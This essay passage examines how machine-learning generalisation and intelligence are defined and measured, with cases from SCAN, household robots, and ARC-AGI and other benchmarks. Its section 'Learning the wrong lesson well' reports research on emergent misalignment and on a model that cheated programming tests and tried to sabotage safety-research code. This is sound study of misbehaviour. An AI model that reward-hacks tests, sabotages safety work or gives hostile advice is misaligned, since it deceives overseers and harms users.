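The principle of compositionality is also empty until someone specifies the parts and the rules. If every sentence counts as a single part with its own meaning, any language satisfies the principle. Hupkes and colleagues point out that a model which handles new sequences must be recombining some parts by some rule. They think the interesting question is whether those are the parts and rules that people believe underlie the language. This is the same problem as choosing between "green" and "grue", because what counts as a new combination of old parts depends on which parts one starts with.

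Some shifts do not fit any of the five types. After the party, for example, the best rule for the kitchen changed, although no plate was a new combination of familiar parts. Hupkes's later taxonomy treats handling such combinations as just one of several types of generalisation. Jang's claim about structure is therefore not a complete definition, though it describes an important family of new cases.

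### "Wash many dishes"

Jang raises a case that does not fit clearly into one of the five types. A robot has learned to "stack many blocks" and to "wash a dish", and someone tells it to "wash many dishes". This could test systematicity, because the robot has to combine "many" with a new activity, or productivity, because it has to repeat a familiar task more times than before. Productivity can also be measured in several ways. A story might go beyond those in training by having more words, more deeply nested clauses or more characters. Jang asks whether such distinctions matter, since even the definitions of basic linguistic structures become unclear when examined closely.

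How we describe the skill that should carry over affects how we test the robot. If the skill is combining "many" with "wash", three dishes in a row might be enough. If it is repetition, the number of dishes should be larger than any number in training. A robot that washes each dish correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, would get through three dishes without a mistake 94% of the time but through forty only 45% of the time, so it could pass the first test and fail the second.

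Neither reading covers what the robot should do when the drying rack is full, a problem that never comes up with blocks. A person would dry a few dishes and carry on, using knowledge of kitchens that has little to do with grammar. Jang can reply that a language model learns this from text. That seems right, but then his proposal depends less on the structure of language than on what people have written about the world.

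### Tests of recombination, from SCAN onwards

Early results suggested that networks did not acquire these abilities. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni released SCAN, a collection of commands such as "jump twice" that a network has to translate into sequences of actions. When they divided the commands at random into training and test sets, networks translated almost all the test commands correctly. When the test commands required longer action sequences than those in training, the best network translated about 21% correctly. In another test, the training commands included "jump" only by itself, but used other verbs in phrases such as "walk twice" and "look twice". The best network then translated about 1% of commands such as "jump twice" correctly.

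Hupkes and colleagues describe several later studies. A follow-up that rearranged familiar words found more evidence of systematic generalisation, but Lake, Baroni and their co-authors still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, did better on SCAN, but their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) also reported mixed results, finding that networks that process language captured subtle points of grammar in new sentences but showed no convincing signs of rule-based compositionality.

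Large language models changed this. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues gave an OpenAI model 14 worked examples that showed how to split a SCAN command into shorter ones and translate them in turn. The model then got at least 99% of the commands right however the researchers divided the data. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting got only 16% of the longer commands right. This is good evidence for Jang's view, because the model had been trained on general text and code, not specifically for SCAN. However, the researchers supplied the method of splitting commands, and SCAN had been on the web for four years, so the model may have seen it during training.

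By 2026, SCAN probably measures little in leading systems, since an agent that can solve 80 programming problems in Befunge-98 could presumably write a short program to translate every SCAN command. The five types remain useful for studying small models. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) tests four of them, using a score that combines a model's training accuracy with the gap between its training and test accuracy. It leaves out the fifth, localism, because its models are local by design. So designers can build in at least one of the five properties, although Jang would rather let a model acquire them from data.

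### Robots that follow new instructions

In a project called BC-Z, Jang and his colleagues tested whether a robot could perform new tasks from instructions in words. A pretrained language model turned each instruction into a list of numbers, which went to the robot's controller. The robot completed the task "place bottle in the tray" even though it had never trained on that task or seen the bottle and the tray in the same scene. On 24 tasks absent from its training, it succeeded 44% of the time on average.

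The team also tried to specify new tasks by showing the robot videos of people doing them. Jang reports that they struggled with this for years and saw results only after they trained the system to represent each video the same way as the matching sentence. This is the strongest evidence in his essay that language itself helped, because the videos already gave the system information about the same tasks.

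π0.5 needed data from only about a hundred locations to match a model trained in the test homes, but it also learned from many other sources. The household recordings came to about 400 hours, and in the first phase of training, 97.6% of the examples came from elsewhere, such as other kinds of robot and the web. Black and colleagues removed some of these sources in turn and measured how often the robot put an object named in an instruction in the right place.

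| Training data | Success with familiar kinds of object | Success with unfamiliar kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 83% | 94% |
| without web data | 82% | 74% |
| without laboratory data from other robots | 67% | 49% |
| without data from stationary robots in other homes | 57% | 31% |

The two columns involve different objects, so comparing figures within a column is more informative than comparing them across a row. The web data, which consisted of captioned images, questions about images and pictures with labelled objects, made almost no difference for familiar kinds of object but raised success with unfamiliar ones by 20 points. Learning the names of things evidently helped the robot generalise, though experience from robots in other homes helped more, raising success with unfamiliar objects by 63 points.

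π0.5 also puts its next step into words, such as "pick up the plate", before working out the movements. When the researchers had GPT-4 choose these steps instead, the robot did worse than under any other arrangement they tried, including one in which a human expert chose them. General models have improved a great deal since then, and GPT Astra's control of a humanoid in the HomeBody experiment is close to what Jang had in mind.

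A robot can also generalise to new homes without a language model. Figure's humanoids did so in their trials in 30 homes, as the Korean forum PyTorchKR's *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026) explains. Figure's previous system had started from a model trained on images and text, but the new one started from random parameters and trained only on recordings of human behaviour before learning each job. It folded and put away all the towels in 87 of 140 trials, compared with 12 for an otherwise identical system that skipped the recordings. It also tidied all the toys in 56 trials, compared with 7, and made the bed in 94, compared with 16.

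The number of homes is also a poor measure of a robot's experience when recordings are collected on this scale. *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*, from the Chinese outlet 腾讯科技, reports that Figure collects about 35 minutes of human behaviour every second. At that rate, it would match the 400 hours of household data used to train π0.5 in less than twelve minutes, though recordings of people are not equivalent to recordings of robots.

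Figure trained a separate version of its system for each job, so nobody had to tell the robot what to do. Language matters more when the job varies. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) tested a successor to π0.5 in four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from its training data. On 14 sequences of three to six instructions, the new system was much more reliable than π0.5. It could also handle unusual requests such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate".

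One of their experiments tested instructions that contradicted the training data. In every recording of clearing a table, the rubbish went in the bin and the dishes went in a tub. The researchers then asked for the dishes in the bin and the rubbish in the tub. Earlier models struggled with this, and models trained on such data often ignore the instruction and repeat the familiar routine. π0.7 did much better. The instruction led it to do something the pattern in the data would not have suggested, which is what Jang hoped language could do.

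However, Ai and colleagues found that words were often not enough. "Open the fridge door" does not specify how to grip the handle, and it is hard to describe exactly what a neatly folded T-shirt looks like. They therefore used a second model to generate pictures of what the robot should achieve next. In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training only on the opposite task, and the pictures were critical to its success. A person coached the robot step by step through another new task, putting a sweet potato in an air fryer. The coach did much of the generalising by working out which familiar steps made up the new task. The researchers could then use the coaching to train a model to give the instructions.

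π0.7 also puts into practice an idea from *Just Ask for Generalization*, which is to train a model on good and bad attempts alike, describe each one, and then ask for a good one. Jang considered language ideal for these descriptions because it can express so many differences between attempts. Ai and colleagues mostly used simpler labels, including the length of each attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5 and a note of any mistakes. Without these labels, the robot completed fewer tasks per hour.

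Results like these are still rare. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, reviewed the abilities of robots in February 2026 and found that few demonstrations showed transfer to new homes or objects. Among household tasks, the exceptions were folding laundry and tidying. They listed unfamiliar appliance controls, nearly full dishwashers and dried-on food among the unsolved problems, all of which a dish-washing robot would soon encounter.

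### Learning the wrong lesson well

A system can also carry over something its developers did not want. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play a video game in which it earned a reward for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end. This is called goal misgeneralisation. In training, getting the coin and going to the end had earned exactly the same reward, so the reward did not distinguish the intended goal from the other. The failure became rarer as the researchers put the coin in random places in more of the training levels.

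Language models can extend their training in more surprising ways. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer containing an undisclosed security flaw. They then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning they were hostile to people, gave harmful advice or were otherwise contrary to human interests. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, the figure was about 6%. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the eight questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment.

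They also trained a model on the same flawed code but changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. That model did not become broadly misaligned. Since the code was the same, the difference must have come from the wording of the requests.

Later studies made the effect stronger and began to explain it. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2025) produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers were misaligned, and the effect appeared in models with as few as half a billion parameters. They could also train a model to give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise, but only by penalising changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to the broadly misaligned version, which fitted the data more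 efficiently. The model's inductive bias therefore favoured generalising the bad behaviour over confining it to medicine.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, changed the learning schedule to look for a narrow solution, in which a model fits the training data equally well but stays better aligned on other questions. They found no strong case of one. The misalignment was broad but uneven, and answers to some questions were much worse than answers to others. The models' internal activity on a question before fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the answer would be afterwards. How a model extends a narrow lesson therefore seems to depend partly on what it learned before fine-tuning.

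The wording of a training prompt can change what a model carries over from learning to cheat. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic described a model that had learned to pass programming tests without solving the problems. It also tried to sabotage code for safety research in 12% of trials. The researchers then repeated the training with a line in the prompt that presented this kind of cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but its misalignment in other situations fell by 75–90%.

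All these models generalised, since they applied what they had learned to very different situations. We can call the result a failure only if we know what the training examples were for, and the examples do not contain that information. Most people would have expected Betley's model to write insecure code and otherwise behave as before, but the 6,000 examples fit a generally malicious assistant just as well. Someone who wanted dialogue for a villain might have preferred that outcome. Calling generalisation "correct" therefore requires a human judgement about what the model was meant to learn.

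### Whether words settle what was meant

The security-class requests and the line in Anthropic's prompt strongly support part of Jang's proposal. In both cases, a small change in wording affected how a model extended the same behaviour to new situations. Words can therefore help communicate the human judgement that the examples leave out.

But people have to extend words to new cases too. If the dish-washing team tells its robot to "wash everything that is dirty", the robot has to decide whether this includes a chopping board with a permanent stain, or a cast-iron pan whose dark coating is supposed to stay on. A language model would probably get both right, because people have written a great deal about chopping boards and cast iron. It would have less information about a material that went on sale after it was trained. The team could define "dirty", but Kripke's argument about "plus" applies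 equally to the words in the definition, so the instruction would still be ambiguous.

Jang partly anticipates this objection. He quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who complained that the early language model GPT-2 was a model of how people use words, not of ideas. Jang replies that a word's meaning is just how people use it. If he is right, a language model contains an unusually full record of how people have extended words to new cases so far, which is useful even if it does not determine every future case.

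The reply also revives Goodman's answer to the "grue" problem, that "green" is better entrenched. Unlike an untrained network, a language model has learned from an enormous number of past predictions made by people, so it can favour "green" for much the same reason people do.

But entrenchment does not make predictions right, and Jang's proposal has the same limit. In the kitchen with patterned crockery, a robot could understand "dirty" exactly as its owners do and still misjudge most of the plates that appear marked, because the pattern looks like dirt on camera. The robot can know what people mean by a word without knowing whether its evidence is still reliable. It could learn from text that some plates have patterns, but it would still have to recognise that the plates in this kitchen do.

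People and machines may also draw different lessons from the same experience. Filip Ilievski and colleagues (2025) write that cognitive scientists mostly study how people form abstractions and concepts, while machine-learning researchers mostly study how well a model performs outside its training domain. They also note that "generalisation" can mean the process of forming a general rule, the rule itself, or its application to new cases. They argue that people and AI systems that work together need ways to align their generalisations.

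A person and a robot could agree about every dish they have handled and still follow different rules. Suppose a wooden bowl cracks in the dishwasher and its owner tells the robot, "Don't do that again." The owner probably means that wooden things should stay out of the dishwasher. The robot might learn to keep only that bowl out, or all bowls. It could ask whether the instruction also covers wooden spoons, and the answer would settle that case without anyone defining the whole category.

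## Measures of intelligence that rest on generalisation

Jang saw better generalisation as a large part of what would make machines smarter. Some researchers go further and define intelligence by how well a system generalises. If they are right, a complete definition of generalisation would also be a definition of intelligence, and might be just as hard to find.

### A sum over all environments

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed dozens of definitions from psychology and computer science into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards from an environment, such as a game or a kitchen, and chooses actions. The range matters because a system can excel in one environment and fail in others. If someone changed the rules of chess, Garry Kasparov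 would still be a formidable player, but IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

To turn this into a number, Legg and Hutter add up an agent's results over every environment whose behaviour a computer program can describe:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ.

V(π, μ) is the expected total reward of agent π in environment μ, scaled so that it never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of its shortest description as a program. Since there are infinitely many environments, they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter, like Solomonoff, halve the weight for each extra bit of K(μ), which favours agents that follow Occam's razor.

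Two small environments adapted from their paper show how the sum works. Each has two buttons.

- **Alternation.** From round 2 onwards, the agent earns 2^(−k) in round k if it presses a different button from the one before.
- **Slide.** At the bottom of a playground slide, "rest" earns 2^(−k−4) in round k and "climb" earns nothing. In the round after a climb, the agent slides down whichever button it presses and earns 2^(−k).

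Suppose a short-sighted agent always takes the larger immediate reward and needs no time to learn what the buttons do. In the alternation game, it alternates perfectly and earns 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1/2. On the slide, it always rests and earns only 1/32 + 1/64 + … = 1/16. A second agent, the climber, always presses the second button, which is "climb" on the slide. It earns 1/4 + 1/16 + … = 1/3 on the slide and nothing in the alternation game. The table gives each agent's score from these two environments, in ten-thousandths.

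| Length of the shortest descriptions | Short-sighted agent | Climber |
|---|---|---|
| alternation 10 bits, slide 12 bits | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| alternation 12 bits, slide 10 bits | 1.8 | 3.3 |

The agents behave the same way in both rows, but their ranking reverses because the descriptions differ in length. These lengths depend on the reference machine, which is in effect the programming language used for the descriptions. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that changing the reference machine can change which agent is more intelligent, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

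Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence measure is uncomputable because it depends on Kolmogorov complexity, which is itself uncomputable. They therefore offer it as a definition rather than a test, and suggest estimating it by trying an agent on randomly generated programs. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, found that building a practical test was not straightforward. Others object to giving simpler environments more weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

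### Rigging the reference machine

Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* how much the choice of reference machine can matter. An environment might begin with a choice between two buttons, one leading to "heaven", where every later reward is the highest possible, and the other to "hell", where every later reward is zero. A reference machine can give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Any agent that presses the heaven button first then scores above 0.999, and any agent that presses the other scores below 0.001, whatever else they can do.

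Since either button can lead to heaven, there is a reference machine on which an agent that does nothing scores almost the maximum. AIXI is a theoretical agent that Hutter designed to get the highest possible score on a given machine. But on a different machine, its score can be close to zero while other agents score close to 1.

This is a more serious problem than the dependence on language in Solomonoff's method of prediction, where a bad choice of language does limited damage because each mistake brings evidence against the wrong hypothesis. An agent that chooses its own actions may never see such evidence. Leike and Hutter describe a "dogmatic" agent that begins with a strong belief that departing from a certain habit leads to hell. While it keeps to the habit, the world looks exactly as it would if the belief were false, so no observation weakens the belief. The belief can be so strong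 that the agent expects less than 1% of the maximum reward from trying anything else, so it never gives up a habit that it expects to yield more than 1%.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and their result does not show that measures based on different ordinary programming languages would give real agents very different scores. But someone who wants to exclude the unnatural machines has to define a natural one, which is Goodman's problem again, with reference machines in place of colour words. Leike and Hutter describe a failed attempt to do this, and point out that if a natural machine must be easy to simulate on some other machine, one still has to choose that other machine. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence.

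### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that a system with enough training data or built-in knowledge can become very good at a task while hardly generalising at all. When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program's skill doesn't support the same inference, because its programmers may have supplied the knowledge. Chollet concludes that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks.

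Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developers have met. Suppose the developers of a dish-washing robot know about patterned crockery and write a rule for it. If the robot then copes with its first patterned plate, it has generalised only in the system-centric sense.

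Chollet also distinguishes several levels.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| none | cases about which nothing is uncertain | a noughts-and-crosses program that checks every possible game |
| local | new cases from a known distribution | telling cats from dogs in new photographs |
| broad | a wide category of related tasks, including situations its developers could not foresee | making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen |
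| extreme | entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | human beings, the only clear example in 2019 |

On Chollet's scale, PAC learning belongs to the local level, and Jang's question about washing dishes in any home belongs to the broad one. A sorting program that someone has proved correct is at the bottom. For Chollet, it does not generalise to new lists, because its success on them was never in doubt. But Rocha and colleagues, who require a model to contain the exact mechanism behind its data, would treat the same program as an ideal example of generalisation.

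### Skill-acquisition efficiency

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks. For a single task and a single course of training, the core of his formula is

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience).

Priors are the information about the solution that the system has before training, and experience is the information it gains from the training data. The full measure averages this ratio over the possible courses of training and over tasks, weighting each task by the value of being good at it.

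Generalisation difficulty is

GD = H(S | T) / H(S).

T is the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training situations, and S is the shortest program that does well enough on the test situations. H(S) is the Kolmogorov complexity of S, and H(S | T) is the number of bits needed to produce S given T. The difficulty is 0 if the simplest rule that fits the training data also works in the test, and 1 if that rule is no help.

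For example, suppose all the training emeralds date from before 2030 and all the test emeralds from after it, and that "green" again takes 100 bits and "grue" 130. If emeralds stay green, T and S are both "green" and the difficulty is 0. If emeralds turn blue in 2030, S is "grue", which takes 30 bits more than T, so the difficulty is 30/130, or about 0.23. In a language with "grue" and "bleen" as basic terms, the difficulty is about 0.23 if emeralds stay green and 0 if they turn blue.

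To take developers into account, Chollet also subtracts whatever the system's initial state reveals about S. The table compares three systems that all eventually solve the same task. Each figure except the ratio is a share of the information in the solution. Experience counts only information that the system has not yet absorbed, so a slow learner accumulates more experience.

| System | Difficulty | Priors | Experience | Ratio |
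|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| slow learner | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.56 |
| solution built in by the developers | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary test of skill would give all three the same mark.

Nobody can calculate these figures for a real system. Difficulty, priors and experience all depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable, and the shortest solution S is usually unknown. Even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to choose the range of tasks, the level of skill that counts as a solution and the value of each task. Chollet calls this value function a "subjective frame of reference". To measure human-like intelligence, he would give no value to tasks irrelevant to human life.

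He does not present this as the only correct definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence*, a 2024 dialogue, seems right to accept that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but to doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to it.

### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet's practical substitute for the formula was a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rule differs from puzzle to puzzle, and the test puzzles are secret. To control for priors, Chollet designed the puzzles to require only the "core knowledge" that psychologists think people are born with, about objects, goal-directed behaviour, small numbers and simple geometry.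 He excluded language and learned symbols such as arrows.

The winner of the first contest, in 2020, solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 model scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, has the same format but harder rules. The winning contest score rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

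Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard after twelve hours on four graphics processors. Several copies of an open language model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another stage checked and revised their answers.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan a way to reach it. People can solve all of the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, gives results for two kinds of harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The standard harness carries forward any notes the model saves. The other, a provider adapter, also preserves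 the model's internal reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table combines these results from September 2026 with the December scores that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The September runs cost about $26,000 with the standard harness and $19,000 with the adapter. With the standard harness, more reasoning made the test cheaper. At medium effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6%, and the test cost more, about $48,000, because the model took more actions to solve each game.

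### What a high score measures

These scores are strong evidence that leading models can generalise to unfamiliar games. According to ARC Prize, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, so it did not succeed just by trying everything. It wrote out each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning.

The scores are much weaker evidence about intelligence in Chollet's sense, because they do not include the denominator of his formula. A language model has been trained on much of the web, and nobody outside the company knows how much of that training helps with the games. Chollet wrote in 2019 that a test of this kind should not be used on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes, a rule that excludes every model in the table.

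Keeping the games secret helps only partly. Chollet had criticised earlier tests that used new levels of a familiar game, because a new level comes from a known distribution and requires only local generalisation. A developer could reduce ARC-AGI-3 to a similar test by training a model on thousands of home-made puzzle games, since the hidden games would then be new examples of a familiar kind.

Scores also depend on the harness, the software through which the model is run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that its engineers were puzzled by the low scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved a longstanding problem in mathematics. Scores tripled once they let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history. NVIDIA (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 went from 30% to 100% inside a more elaborate agent system. A low score can therefore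 mean that the software discarded what the model had worked out. It is less clear whether a good harness is part of the system or help from its developers. Remembering one's own reasoning is useful for almost any task, so a general-purpose harness seems a fair part of the system, whereas hints about the games would not.

ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against the cost per task as a key measure of efficiency. But that cost mostly reflects computation during the test, while Chollet's formula concerns knowledge and data acquired beforehand.

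Much smaller systems show how far a system's score can differ from its rank on Chollet's measure. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained only on about a thousand ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden. Its score is far below o3's, but it had so little experience that it might rank higher on Chollet's measure. Priors can also make a system cheap to run. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program without a neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Its built-in detectors for core knowledge would count against it under Chollet's formula.

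The claim that the tests isolate generalisation from prior knowledge has therefore not held up for large models. ARC Prize now has the more modest aim of measuring the remaining gap between AI and people, and it designs a new version of the test when models close the gap on the current one. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will test whether models can invent new ideas.

### Lists of abilities

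Another approach is to list the abilities an intelligent system should have and test each one. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues did this in *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching or exceeding the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten abilities from a leading psychological theory of human intelligence, including general knowledge, mathematics, reasoning about new problems, working memory and visual processing. Each ability contributes up to 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, and both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

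Such a list avoids uncomputable quantities and shows where a system is weak, but it measures which abilities a system has rather than how it acquires them. Only some items, such as reasoning about new problems, directly concern generalisation, and a developer could raise the score for general knowledge by adding training data. Chollet had argued for leaving out acquired abilities of this kind because they are hard to distinguish from skills.

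The equal weights are also a choice. Dropping long-term memory storage from the list would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 63%. Doubling its weight and reducing the others equally to compensate would lower the total to 51%. A theory of human abilities can suggest what to include, but it does not determine how much each ability should count in a machine.

### Can anyone sample human behaviour?

All these measures are based on the assumption that machines could in principle score well. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that general intelligence is impossible for machines because human behaviour has no fixed distribution from which to draw training data.

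Their argument depends on the idea of an ergodic process, in which following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. The average of the two factors is 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But one gain and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a typical player loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with £100, the average after 100 rounds is about £13,000, while a typical player has 52p.

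Landgrebe and Smith then reason as follows:

1. The guarantees of machine learning assume that later cases come from the same distribution as the training data.
2. People and their surroundings are complex, non-ergodic systems that keep producing situations unlike earlier ones.
3. Any sample of human behaviour is therefore inadequate, and a low error in training guarantees nothing about the future.
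4. Computers can only run mathematical models, and nobody can obtain an adequate model of such systems, so no machine will have general intelligence.

The first and third steps are right that a low training error alone guarantees nothing about performance on a different distribution. But a system can still generalise without a guarantee, and other assumptions, such as sparsity, can provide a guarantee. The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can be easy to learn. Nobody can predict one player's long-run wealth from the group's average, but anyone who watches a few hundred rounds can work out the two factors and their probabilities, which never change. Landgrebe and Smith reply that this simple case does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but they need to show that real systems lack such stable relations, which does not follow from non-ergodicity alone.

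Their own view of people also creates a difficulty. They believe that human beings are wholly physical and that the brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, which means that some physical systems can do this. They answer that simulating a brain would require the state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure. This is a good argument against copying a brain particle by particle, but it does not rule out training a different system that copes equally well.

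Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger case against relying on benchmarks. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 SWE-bench Verified programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and several companies' models could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory. Landgrebe and Smith concede that such failures in benchmarks do not prove their thesis, but they predict that tests with new, secret material will show that machines cannot cope with token sequences absent from their training data.

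As worded, that prediction is false. Even with only ten plausible choices for each word, there are 10^20 possible twenty-word sentences, far more than any training set contains, and language models routinely handle new ones. Models have also succeeded on harder tasks. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of ARC-AGI-3's hidden games, and coding agents wrote working programs in the obscure languages of EsoLang-Bench. Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, and no training set could have contained that proof.

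Landgrebe and Smith could answer that games, programs and proofs have fixed rules, and that their argument concerns open-ended settings such as conversation and everyday life. The evidence in those settings is less one-sided, since Figure's robots completed only 56% of their trials in unfamiliar homes. But this result measures what one company's robots could do in September 2026, and it gives no reason to think the success rate cannot rise. People also have no guarantee that their experience will carry over to new situations, yet Landgrebe and Smith do not conclude that people lack intelligence.

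### As hard to define as intelligence?

Definitions of broad generalisation and of intelligence both need a weighting over possible tasks. The weights cannot be derived from data, because they determine how much each observation should count. Legg and Hutter's weights depend on a reference machine, Chollet's on the value someone places on each task, and Hendrycks's on a decision to count ten abilities equally. For robustness, someone has to choose which kitchens belong in the set of possible distributions. Weighting every conceivable task equally does not solve the problem, because all learners then have the same average performance, by the no-free-lunch theorem.

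The parallel between generalisation and intelligence fails when the task and the shift are fixed. "The error of this rule rises by at most 0.05 when a household rinses its plates" is an exact claim about generalisation that anyone can check without taking a view on the value of other tasks. No similar claim can be made about intelligence, because people use the word partly to mean ability that extends beyond any one task.

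A system can generalise very well without being intelligent. Wei's addition network can add numbers far longer than those in its training, but it can do nothing else. A spam filter that still works after ten years of changes in spam has generalised better than most systems, though nobody would call it intelligent.

Defining intelligence, unlike defining generalisation, also requires deciding whether it lies in what a system can do or in how it came to be able to do it. A team that only wants clean dishes in a stated range of kitchens does not have to decide this. Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's would differ on this point even if everyone agreed on the weight of every task. Leike and Hutter point out that a table listing AIXI's actions for a long enough initial period would score almost as well as AIXI on Legg and Hutter's measure. The table would score nothing on Chollet's measure,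 because its developers had supplied all the answers.
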